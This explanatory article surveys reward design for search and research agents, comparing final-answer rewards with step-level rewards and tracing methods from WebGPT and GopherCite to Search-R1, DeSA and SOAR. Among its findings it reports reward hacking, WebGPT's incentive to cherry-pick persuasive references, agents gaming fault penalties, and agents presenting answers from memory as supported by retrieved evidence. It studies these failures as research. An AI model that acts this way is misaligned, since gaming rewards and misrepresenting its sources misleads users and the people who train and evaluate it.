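# Step-level rewards and final-answer rewards for search and research agents

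## What does it mean to reward a step rather than an answer?

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by alternating between reasoning, sending queries to a search engine and reading the results. Older retrieval-augmented generation systems, which give a model retrieved documents before it answers, typically search once and write once. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* that a search agent instead decides when to search, how to word a query and how to use the results. Research agents, which companies usually market as "deep research", do the same at greater length on the open web or in a user's own files, and finish with either a short answer or a report with citations.

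Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a question, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and a training algorithm makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The reward can depend on the final answer alone or also on the steps that led to it. Final answers are easy to check but give little information about those steps. Scoring the steps provides more information, but is harder to do correctly.

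### One question, step by step

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loop with the question "Which dynasty did the father of Burma's 1171-1174 monarch belong to?" This is a multi-hop question, one whose answer requires several linked facts, usually from different documents. The three facts here are the king who ruled in those years (Naratheinkha), his father (Narathu), and the father's dynasty (Pagan).

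The agent is instructed to reason whenever it gets new information, search if it lacks knowledge, and answer once it needs nothing more. In the attempt that Huang and colleagues reproduce, its first query was "Burma monarch 1171-1174 father king dynasty". The search engine, a fixed retriever over Wikipedia split into 100-word passages, returned three passages, titled Narathu, Naratheinkha and Saw Lu. The Naratheinkha passage identifies the monarch and the Narathu passage gives the dynasty, but the search did not return the passage that establishes who Naratheinkha's father was. A careful agent would search for this before answering "Pagan dynasty", but an agent that skipped the second search could still be right, since a king's father usually belongs to the same dynasty.

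In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its reasoning between one pair of tags and its search query between another. When the closing tag of a query appears, the software pauses the model, runs the search, inserts the results into the text between a third pair of tags, and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model writes an answer between answer tags or reaches its limit on actions. If a stretch of text contains neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a message saying that the action was wrong and needs rethinking. One round of reasoning, query and results is called a step, or turn. The whole record, from first thought to final answer, is called a trajectory, or rollout.

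### Scoring the answer

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. The strictest common version is exact match (EM), which is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer). If the reference is "Pagan dynasty" and the agent writes "Pagan dynasty of Burma", EM is 0, while F1 is about 0.67 because precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/2. Cover exact match, a looser score that *R1-Searcher* (2025) uses for evaluation, is 1 if the reference occurs anywhere in the answer. It gives this answer full marks, but it would also give full marks to an answer that listed every Burmese dynasty.

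Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on EM alone. They left out the small reward that other systems add for following the tag format, because their model already kept to the format. *ReSearch* (2025), a similar system from the same month, uses F1 plus a format check as its reward.

Rules like these need questions with short, known answers, and eight sets of them recur in experiments on search agents:

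- HotpotQA has about 113,000 Wikipedia questions. Crowd workers wrote them to require more than one document and, as Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, explain, also marked the sentences that support each answer.
- 2WikiMultihopQA has questions of two to four hops, with the supporting facts in two to four paragraphs, according to the description in *Locate Then Ask* (2022).
- MuSiQue builds multi-hop questions by chaining single-hop ones, so that later parts depend on earlier answers.
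- Bamboogle is a multi-hop set of only 125 questions, so a single answer moves the score by 0.8 points.
- Natural Questions holds general factual questions. Search-R1 trained on it together with HotpotQA.
- TriviaQA is another single-hop set. Yang and colleagues observe that a few nearby sentences in one paragraph settle most of its questions.
- PopQA, also single-hop, comes from work on when to trust a model's parametric memory, meaning what it can recall from training without searching.
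- BrowseComp, from OpenAI, has 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but, as *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes them, have short answers that are easy to verify. An agent may have to go through tens or even hundreds of websites, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025).

### Scoring the route

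A process reward, or step reward, depends on something that happens before the final answer. The examples below show several things it can depend on. They come from methods that Huang and colleagues review and from the survey by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*.

- The query. StepSearch compares the words of the agent's query with reference keywords for the sub-question at hand. On the Burma question, a second query with "Naratheinkha" and "father" in it should do well.
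- The search call as such. MT-GRPO pays a small amount whenever a call is well formed and runs without error, whatever it brings back.
- The retrieved text. MT-GRPO also pays when the returned snippets contain a correct answer. StepSearch pays for evidence that earlier rounds lacked and deducts for repeats.
- The reasoning. CW-GRPO has a second language model judge whether the reasoning in a search round is correct and whether the retrieval was useful.
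- The citation. STAMP checks cited evidence against a reference graph and traces it back to the search that first turned it up.
- The decision to search again or stop. HiPRAG scores whether a search was necessary at all.

The boundary between step rewards and outcome rewards is a little blurry in the literature. Li and colleagues classify rewards largely by when they arrive, so they count a bonus for varied queries as outcome-level if the trainer gives it once, at the end. For the present dispute, what a reward depends on matters more than its timing, and this bonus depends on the queries whenever it arrives.

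### From a score to an update

A reward does nothing until a training algorithm converts it into changes in the model. The algorithm behind much of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimisation, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt is likely to go. GRPO drops the second model and uses the other attempts at the same question as the yardstick. For each question it samples a group of attempts, scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives attempt $i$ the advantage

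$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The advantage measures how far an attempt scored above or below its group's average, in units of the group's spread. Training raises the probability of every token (word or word fragment) in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it in an attempt with a negative one. It also limits the size of each update, penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, and divides each attempt's contribution by its length so that long attempts don't dominate.

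A search agent's transcript includes retrieved passages that the agent did not write. Updating the model on those passages would train it to produce Wikipedia paragraphs. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens so that only the words the model generated enter the calculation, and most later systems do the same. As a result, a reward for good retrieved text has to be assigned to words the model wrote, and the system's designers have to choose which ones.

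Suppose that four attempts at the Burma question score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. (These figures use the population formula, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Huang and colleagues divide by one fewer than the group size, which gives +1.5 and −0.5. The choice does not affect the points below.) Every token the model wrote in the successful attempt gets the same +1.73, whether it belongs to a good query, a wasted one, a muddled thought or the answer. A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts succeed, so if three of the four had been right, each of those three would have received only +0.58.

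If all four attempts score 0, every numerator is zero and so is every advantage, even if one attempt found two of the three facts and the other three found nothing. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The update then consists only of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The same happens if all four answers are correct.

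### Two complaints against outcome rewards

The credit-assignment problem is deciding which steps of a trajectory deserve credit or blame for its result, and GRPO with an outcome reward does little to solve it. If an agent searches well and then misreads the last passage, its good queries get an advantage of −0.58, while the queries of an agent that searched aimlessly and guessed "Pagan" get +1.73.

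Over thousands of questions, these errors partly cancel out. Good queries occur more often in attempts that succeed than in attempts that fail, so on balance training reinforces them. Li and colleagues describe a single advantage for the whole trajectory as simple and robust, but potentially slow to carry credit back to early steps that mattered. But averaging doesn't correct habits that seldom change the answer, such as sloppy searching when the model can recall or guess the answer anyway. How badly agents search after this kind of training is an empirical question.

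The other complaint concerns ties, where every attempt in a group gets the same score and averaging can't help because there is no signal to average. On hard questions whole groups fail together, and those are the questions we most want the agent to learn from. Huang and colleagues saved 768 groups of five attempts from short training runs, and in 332 of them all five attempts had the same answer score. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Lin and colleagues describe, filters out questions that every attempt gets right or every attempt gets wrong. This saves computation but discards the partial progress in the failed attempts.

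A step reward can break the tie, and Huang and colleagues distinguish two ways of using it. The first adds the step score to the answer score before calculating the advantage. Complete evidence earns a quarter of a point, so an attempt that found two of the three facts earns about 0.17, and the group's rewards become 0.17, 0, 0, 0. That attempt's advantage is then +1.73 and the others' are −0.58, the same as if it alone had answered correctly, because dividing by the spread removes the size of the bonus. In a tied group, a small bonus for evidence therefore pushes the model as hard as a right answer would, and shrinking the bonus hardly weakens the push. In a mixed group the size does matter. If one attempt answers correctly without finding any evidence and another finds two facts but answers wrongly, the second attempt's advantage rises from −0.58 to about −0.30, so the better search is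 still penalized.

The second way keeps the answer's advantage unchanged and adds a separate term to the query's tokens. This term compares what each attempt's search gained with what the other attempts gained at the same step, so a below-average search can lose credit even in a successful attempt. In the tied Burma group, the query that found two facts gains credit, the queries that found nothing lose credit, and the rest of each transcript is unaffected.

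*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, had already described a third arrangement, for maths rather than search. In this variant, a trained model scores each step of a solution, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps, leaving out earlier ones. This beat the outcome-only version on the paper's two benchmarks, though a step in a maths solution is probably easier to judge than a web search.

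### The complaint against step rewards

Rewarding a step requires a rule for what counts as a good one, and different rules can give the same step very different scores. Under one of the rules that Huang and colleagues compare, which counts the annotated facts found so far, the Burma query scores 0.67. Under another, which counts a fact only once the facts it depends on have been found, it scores 0.33, because the father link is missing. A rule that only checks for the correct answer in the retrieved text would presumably give it 1, since the passage on Narathu mentions the Pagan dynasty. All three rules are reasonable, and each would train a somewhat different searcher.

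Step labels can be wrong even when people write them by hand. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the annotations are wrong in PRM800K, a set of step-by-step labels for mathematical reasoning by well-trained annotators. Li and colleagues warn that dense process rewards can also lead to reward hacking, in which the agent raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, or cause the agent to avoid its tools altogether.

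Step-level rewards can also require more detailed labels. To compare their rules, Huang and colleagues built 14,000 training questions, each labeled with its sub-questions, their answers, the order in which the sub-questions depend on one another, and the location of every supporting passage in a corpus of over 29 million. Jin and colleagues needed only the answer to each question.

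## How did training models to browse move from human judgement to final-answer rewards?

Between 2021 and 2025, the usual reward for a browsing model changed from a prediction of what human raters would prefer to a comparison of the model's short answer with a reference answer. The early systems needed tens of thousands of human ratings, which covered both the answers and their sources. By 2025 researchers could train on existing question sets without new ratings, but they no longer checked the sources.

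### WebGPT: a reward for answers that people prefer

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". A typical question, such as why we decided that certain words were "bad", needs an answer of a paragraph or more and has no answer key.

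At each step, the model reads a summary of its current state, including the question and the text of the current page, and issues one command. It can run a Bing search, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. Each step starts with a fresh context, so the summary is the model's only record of earlier steps. Quoting a passage saves it as a reference, along with the page's title and domain name. When browsing ends, the model receives the question and its saved references and writes the answer.

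Training used two kinds of human data. People answered questions themselves in a graphical version of the browser, which produced about 6,000 demonstrations for the model to imitate. People also compared pairs of model-written answers, each with its own references, about 21,500 times. They were told to favor answers that were relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy sources, but training used only their overall verdict of better, worse or equally good.

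From these verdicts Nakano and colleagues trained a reward model, which reads a question and an answer with its references and returns a number $r$. The numbers are scaled so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If one answer scores a point higher than another, it has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The agent receives this score once, at the end of an attempt. The score depends on the answer and its supporting quotations, so it is slightly broader than a pure outcome reward. But the reward model is not given the agent's queries, the pages it opened and abandoned, or the passages it chose not to quote.

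The score could be used for reinforcement learning or for best-of-n selection, which leaves the model unchanged, samples several answers (up to 64) and keeps the one with the highest score. Selection helped more, and adding reinforcement learning to it improved results little, so the main evaluations used selection with a model trained by imitation.

Each browsing session and the answer written from it shared a single score. Answer writing explained slightly more of the variation in that score than browsing did, even though browsing took many more steps. Nakano and colleagues therefore followed each full training attempt with 15 shorter ones that reused its references and only rewrote the answer, which roughly doubled the efficiency of training.

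In the main result, raters preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Imitation alone would not be expected to exceed 50%, so the system probably learned something from the comparisons that it had not learned from the demonstrations. Against the highest-voted Reddit answers, the figure was 69%. That comparison is less informative because the raters had minimal instructions and, even with citations removed from the model's answers, could have told the answers apart by style.

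The references were there mainly to help the raters. Checking an arbitrary claim can take expertise and a lot of searching. Checking whether a few passages support the claim is easier, and raters agree more often about it. However, a rater who sees only the passages the agent chose can't tell what it left out. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this in the model's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question. In one failure they picked out, the question was whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, and the model began its reply by affirming that thought can make a wish come true.

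That question comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across the set, WebGPT's best model gave true answers 75% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. It did better than GPT-3 but worse than people. Citations made its answers look more authoritative, so readers may be more likely to accept the false ones.

### GopherCite: a reward for supported claims

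Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, made whether the evidence supported an answer a separate part of the judgement. GopherCite, their 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, forwards the user's question to Google rather than learning to search. It then reads the results and writes a claim followed by a quotation, which software forces to match the source word for word.

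Raters judged each response on two criteria. An answer was *plausible* if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in conversation, and *supported* if the quotation alone was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. When asked when the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave an exact date and quoted lyrics that contain no date. The raters marked the answer plausible but unsupported. An exact-match reward would depend only on the date.

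The raters also chose which of two responses they preferred. Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on 33,242 such pairs to predict both the preference and whether a response was plausible and supported. The raters and the reward model were both given the quotation without the surrounding document. Like the WebGPT team, Menick and colleagues used the reward model for reinforcement learning and for choosing among sampled answers.

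On 115 questions from Natural Questions, raters judged the system's best answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time, against 83.5% for the dataset's own answers and evidence. On 121 ELI5 questions, the system's figure was 67%. Because the samples are small, each figure has a margin of error of six or seven points.

GopherCite also used the reward model to decide when to abstain, returning "I don't know" if the best answer's score fell below a threshold. When it attempted about 70% of the questions, the share of plausible and supported answers rose to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5. The reward model's scores therefore identified weak answers, at least roughly.

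Support was a poor proxy for truth when the questions were misleading. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative, about the same as the underlying model without quotations (21.2%). Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Requiring a quotation is part of the problem, because few pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the false answer is easier to support than the true one.

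Menick and colleagues also point out that a verbatim quotation can still mislead, for instance if it comes from a study that several others failed to replicate. Their method does not try to show that the model gave its answer because of the quotation. So even the most demanding reward of this period depended on the relation between a claim and a passage, not on how the agent reached them.

### Outcome and process in mathematics

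The first careful experiments on whether to reward results or steps were in mathematics, where final answers are easy to check and people can also check the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model.

The outcome-based version started from a model prompted with five worked examples. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, was fine-tuned on those that reached the right number, and then repeated the cycle. The process-based version learned to imitate full solutions written by people. The outcome-based method needs one to four tokens of human-supplied text per problem, compared with hundreds for imitation.

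The outcome-trained and process-trained models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Uesato and colleagues then had people check the solutions with correct final answers for mistakes in the reasoning. They found at least one mistake in 19.8% of these solutions from the outcome-trained model and 11.4% from the process-trained model. These rates are noisy because the raters often disagreed. The outcome-trained model's rate would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. Still, the difference between the models fits the examples. In a problem about how many face masks a man uses every two days, the outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total of 12.

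Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether solutions ended in the right answer. Its scores for individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Their explanation is that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer itself. When they trained the solver with this reward model instead of directly rewarding correct answers, reasoning errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. A reward model trained on human step labels did no better in reinforcement learning.

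Uesato and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this would carry over to search. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards good steps. That link may be weaker in other domains. A search agent, for example, can recall the answer from its training and search carelessly or not at all. Uesato and colleagues cite question answering, as in GopherCite, as a task where the reasoning matters even if the answer is correct, since a user can hardly rely on an answer without seeing its sources.

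*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more human labels. The OpenAI team collected PRM800K, about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in 75,000 solutions, and used it to train a reward model to predict whether each step was correct. A solution's score is the product of the probabilities for its steps, so one doubtful step lowers the whole score. The team trained a second reward model only on whether final answers were correct, using a training set about ten times as large.

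To test the judges, they had each one pick from many solutions that a fixed model based on GPT-4 had written for each problem, then checked the chosen solution's answer. Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the step-trained judge picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. When it chose from 100 solutions per problem on recent exams in physics, calculus, chemistry and competition mathematics, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained judge and 61.3% for a simple majority vote.

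The two judges had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of judge on the same ones. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so the large step-trained judge labelled the solutions instead. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size. But a few step labels worked about as well as many answer labels, which is how Lightman and colleagues reconcile their result with the tie that Uesato's team found.

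Lightman and colleagues measured how well a judge picks among finished solutions. They did not train the solver by reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that step rewards produce better agents. Training a solver on a judge's scores is a harder test of the judge, because the solver can exploit the judge's flaws without reasoning any better, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns. The labelling errors that *DeepSeekMath* reported in PRM800K are one likely source of such flaws.

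Later researchers replaced much of the human labelling with automatic estimates, but according to *PRO-Step* (2026) their work remained concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. Search steps must also be checked against the retrieved passages. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that it is often unclear whether a single agent action is correct, so trainers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. For example, a query that returns nothing useful may still have been the sensible one to try first.

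### 2025: DeepSeek-R1's recipe meets the search engine

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made the simpler option attractive again. Its training method scored outputs with rules instead of a learned judge, and models trained this way developed behaviours such as checking and correcting their own work. Within two months, researchers had applied the method to search.

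In Search-R1, Jin and colleagues treat the search engine as part of the training environment. The prompt describes the loop of reasoning, searching and answering, and little else. They deliberately left out advice about reflecting or when to search, so that the model would have to learn any such habits through training.

They scored answers by exact match rather than with a learned reward model, partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward and partly because retraining a reward model takes a lot of compute.

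Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters for 500 steps on a single machine with eight GPUs, and later added a 14-billion-parameter model. The agent answered questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. It received three passages per query and could take at most four actions. They used Proximal Policy Optimisation by default, with GRPO as an alternative.

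They compared the result with models that answered directly, models that received retrieved passages once, prompted search agents, a model fine-tuned on examples, and a model trained by the DeepSeek-R1 method without a search engine. Comparing four of these rows separates the effect of training from the effect of search. The figures are exact-match scores for the 7-billion-parameter models, and the average covers seven datasets.

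| System | Outcome-trained? | Can search? | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No | No | 0.134 | 0.183 | 0.031 | 0.181 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | No | Once | 0.349 | 0.299 | 0.058 | 0.304 |
| R1 method without search | Yes | No | 0.297 | 0.242 | 0.083 | 0.276 |
| Search-R1 | Yes | Repeatedly | 0.480 | 0.433 | 0.196 | 0.431 |

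On Natural Questions, where one passage usually suffices, training and retrieval each help, and combining them gains slightly less than the sum of their separate gains. On MuSiQue, whose questions chain several facts, retrieval alone adds 0.027 and training alone 0.052, while Search-R1, which combines them, gains 0.165. Some of that gain must come from being able to search more than once. But the prompted agents could also search repeatedly and scored no higher than 0.072 on MuSiQue, so it seems that training taught the model to use the extra searches. Search-R1 still missed four in five MuSiQue questions.

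Jin and colleagues report gains over the best baseline of 41% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Both figures come from the better starting point at each size, which was the raw pretrained model at 7 billion and the instruction-tuned model at 3 billion. With the other starting points, the gains were about 27% and 12%. On MuSiQue, the model trained from the raw 3-billion version barely beat retrieval-augmented generation (0.049 against 0.047), so a final-answer reward did not reliably teach multi-hop search at that size.

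Several choices unrelated to the reward also changed the scores. Removing the masking of retrieved text lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 0.431 to 0.343. Training the same model with GRPO gave 0.350, and some GRPO runs collapsed after many steps. Returning one passage per search instead of three gave 0.375, and returning five gave 0.400. These differences are as large as many of the improvements that papers on search agents report, so it is hard to credit a better score to a better reward unless everything else stays fixed.

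Jin and colleagues also found that responses got shorter over the first 100 training steps as the model dropped filler, then grew longer as it searched more often and its scores rose. The model received no reward for searching itself, so it presumably searched more because searching led to correct answers.

In one example from Jin and colleagues, the question asks for the birthplace of the singer behind the fragrance *Curious*. The model trained without search asserted that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 searched for the fragrance and found Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It then searched for McComb before answering. Jin and colleagues describe this last search as self-verification, but it could equally be a wasted step, since the previous passage had already named both the city and the state. Exact match gives the correct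 answer a 1 whether or not the last search was useful.

*ReSearch* shares the central idea and gives the model no example reasoning to imitate, but it uses GRPO and rewards F1 instead of exact match. *R1-Searcher* evaluated its agents with cover exact match, a looser metric, so scores from different papers may not be comparable even on the same questions.

### What the answer key leaves out

The main benefit of final-answer rewards was that they required less human labour. WebGPT and GopherCite both depended on paid raters, and GopherCite repeated the cycle of rating and retraining six times. Search-R1 needed no new human judgements, though it relied on reference answers that people had already supplied for both of its training sets. Once those answers exist, a computer can score any number of attempts at almost no cost, which matters because reinforcement learning needs very many attempts.

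The move mainly removed the check that evidence supported the answer. A GopherCite answer with an irrelevant quotation failed even if it was correct, whereas a Search-R1 answer succeeds if it matches the reference answer, whatever the agent read. Search-R1's training data already contained the information for such a check, but its reward didn't use it. HotpotQA comes with its supporting sentences, and the annotators of Natural Questions had marked a passage, usually a paragraph, containing the information needed to answer.

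Exact-match rewards also removed the incentive to abstain. They give zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so an agent loses nothing by guessing and gains if the guess is right. The range of questions narrowed too, because string matching can grade a birthplace or a dynasty but not an explanation of why some words became taboo, the kind of question WebGPT's raters spent most of their time on.

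## Do agents trained only on final answers search soundly?

Exact match scores only the final answer, so several teams have examined the steps trained agents take to reach it. They found many poor searches, and some correct answers that the searches could hardly have supported. It is harder to establish how much the poor searches lower accuracy.

### Missing, repeated and broken searches

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, trained agents of 3 and 7 billion parameters with exact match as the only reward, closely following Search-R1, and tested them on seven question sets. (The similarly titled *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, the source of the Burma example, is a different paper.) They flagged a trajectory if it had any of these faults:

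- No search: the agent answers from memory without calling the search engine.
- Duplicate queries: the agent sends the same query more than once in one attempt.
- Invalid searches: the agent garbles the tags, so the call fails, or sends a blank or meaningless query.

The smaller agent had at least one fault in 23.36% of its trajectories. Its answers matched the reference in 19.78% of the flawed trajectories and 52.04% of the clean ones. The retrieved text contained the correct answer in 43.23% of the flawed trajectories and 64.48% of the clean ones. The larger agent had a wider gap in accuracy, with 17.4% on flawed trajectories and 56.9% on clean ones.

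The exact size of the accuracy gap between clean and flawed trajectories is uncertain. Averaging the smaller agent's retrieval figures for the two groups, weighted by each group's share of trajectories, gives 59.5%, which matches the overall figure Wang and colleagues report. The same calculation for accuracy gives 44.5%, but they report 36.0%. If the accuracy figure for flawed trajectories is right, clean ones would have to be about 41% accurate to give 36.0% overall, still twice the accuracy of flawed ones.

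Even a large gap doesn't show that the faults caused the wrong answers, because a hard question can cause both. For example, an agent asked about an obscure person might find nothing useful with its first query, repeat the query and then guess. Preventing the repeated query might not have led to a correct answer. Wang and colleagues compared all flawed trajectories with all clean ones, not flawed and clean attempts at the same question, so they can't tell whether the faults or the questions' difficulty caused the wrong answers. Part of the retrieval gap also follows by definition, since an agent that never searches retrieves nothing.

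Some of the faults probably cause harm. For example, a duplicate query returns the same three passages and uses up one of the agent's four turns.

But fixing these faults would not prevent most of the failures. Among trajectories that never retrieved the correct answer, 33.3% of the smaller agent's and 19.58% of the larger agent's had one of the faults. In the rest, the queries were well-formed and distinct but retrieved the wrong information.

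Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, tested the quality of an agent's queries. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on exact match and ran it on 2,000 questions that it had not trained on and whose supporting documents were known. At each step, they also gave the untrained model the same search history and asked it to write the next query. The trained agent's queries retrieved 37.23% of the supporting documents, while the untrained model's retrieved 41.73%. But only 4.20% of the trained agent's results overlapped with documents from earlier steps, compared with 7.87% for the untrained model. So training seems to have taught the agent to look in new places but not to write better queries. The comparison slightly favors the untrained model, which was explicitly told to write a query and never had to decide whether to search.

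### What happens when training rewards retrieval first

Changing how an agent searches and then measuring its answers is a better test of cause and effect than sorting finished trajectories. Wang and colleagues did this with a two-stage method called DeSA, short for Decoupling Search-and-Answering. In the first stage, an attempt earns 1 if any retrieved passage contains a reference answer and 0 otherwise, and the agent's own answer earns nothing. The second stage continues from the resulting model and rewards exact match alone. The results for the 3-billion-parameter agent were:

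| Training | Trajectories with a fault | Correct answer retrieved | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 23.36% | 59.50% | 36.0% |
| DeSA, after the retrieval stage | 14.60% | 62.55% | 29.2% |
| DeSA, after the answer stage | 6.96% | 64.50% | 40.3% |

The agent searched better and answered better. On average across the seven question sets, weighted equally, DeSA scored 0.363 against 0.336 for exact-match training with the smaller model, and 0.418 against 0.396 with the larger one. The biggest gain, 11.5 points on Bamboogle, amounts to about 14 questions, and the smaller agent lost two points on Natural Questions. The larger agent's 0.418 is below the 0.431 that Jin and colleagues reached with exact match alone, using a different starting model and training algorithm. So rewarding retrieval helped within one set-up, but other choices mattered at least as much.

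About half of the remaining faults disappeared in the second stage, when the agent was again trained only on a final-answer reward. This complicates the claim that such rewards produce sloppy searching. Their effect seems to depend on how well the agent already searches. A model that starts out searching fairly well gets more correct answers by searching, so the reward reinforces good searches more often.

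Wang and colleagues also penalized the faults directly, deducting 0.2 in the first stage from any attempt with a deficient search. This cut the fault rate after that stage to 5.09%, compared with 14.60% without the penalty, but the final agent's average exact match was lower (0.347 against 0.363). After about 40 training steps, the penalized agent also retrieved the correct answer less often. An agent can avoid penalties by searching cautiously without searching better. The result also suggests that many of the faults are symptoms of a failing search.

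The retrieval reward can also make answers worse. After about 50 steps of the first stage, exact match collapsed while the retrieval score kept rising, because the reward did not depend on the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore switched to the second stage just before the collapse. When they switched later, the agent took much longer to recover its ability to answer.

### Correct answers without the evidence

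In most of these experiments, agents search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that lacks many of the documents the training questions depend on. Zhao and colleagues compared it with the supporting documents listed in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue and found 295,331 documents missing. Of the 9,000 questions in their training sample, 3,321 had supporting evidence that no query could retrieve.

These questions can affect training. The agent trained on exact match answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once, and 831 of those correctly in all eight attempts. That leaves 866 questions, about a tenth of the training set, with both correct and incorrect attempts. The model learns nothing from a question when all eight attempts fail, but mixed results produce training signals that reinforce whatever queries happened to precede a correct answer.

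Zhao and colleagues say only that these signals "may" largely reflect guesses from memory, and an agent can get such a question right in other ways. Another passage may state the same fact as the missing document, or the agent may have part of the evidence and infer the rest, as with the Burmese king whose father probably belonged to the same dynasty. The agent may also be lucky. If a question has two possible answers, an agent that picks at random will be right at least once in eight attempts more than 99% of the time. But it would be right in all eight only once in 256 questions, so luck can't explain most of the 831 questions the agent always answered correctly. The agent must usually have known the answer or found it elsewhere.

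To measure the effect of the missing documents, Zhao and colleagues added them to the corpus and trained the agents again. The retrained agents scored 2 to 6 points higher than the original ones when both were tested on the completed corpus. Scores rose with the exact-match reward and with three methods that assign credit to individual steps. Zhao and colleagues describe the gain as larger than the differences between the training methods. That is roughly true of the best three methods, which were within 2.3 points of each other on the completed corpus, but the fourth trailed the leader by nearly 5 points.

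The ranking of the methods also depended on the corpus. The exact-match agent came first on the completed corpus but third when Zhao and colleagues trained and tested on the old one, where all four methods were within about a point of each other. A published ranking of rewards on the old corpus may therefore partly reflect how each method handles unanswerable questions.

Zhao and colleagues found further support for this explanation when they removed the 3,321 unanswerable questions and trained on the rest, once with each corpus. The choice of corpus then changed scores by only about a point or less. All four methods also did better with the 5,679 answerable questions than with the full 9,000 on the old corpus. The unanswerable questions therefore harmed training, which fits the idea that rewarding unsupported answers teaches bad habits.

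*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a correct answer that the retrieved passages did not support. A Search-R1 agent was asked where the Louisiana Purchase was signed in 1803. The passages it retrieved gave the price, the date and the arrival of the documents in Washington, but not the place of signing. The agent correctly answered Paris from memory.

Huang, Tang and colleagues gave a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents' transcripts and asked whether the reasoning or the answer depended on facts in the retrieved text. They told it to ignore whether the answer was correct. By this test, a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent "fabricated" evidence in 16.08% of cases. The rate was 7.57% when the answer was right and 24.14% when it was wrong. People who checked 200 of the judge's decisions agreed with 197.

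They then tested the effect of unreliable search results during training. They picked 5% of the training questions, all on obscure facts that the model already knew, and replaced the correct passages with misleading ones. An agent would tend to fail on those questions if it trusted its search results instead of its memory. The fabrication rate of the Search-R1 agent rose from 16.08% to 18.23%, and the average exact match of a 7-billion-parameter version fell from 0.415 to 0.376. So a small share of questions that reward memory can make an agent worse on the others.

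### Whether the reasoning uses what the search found

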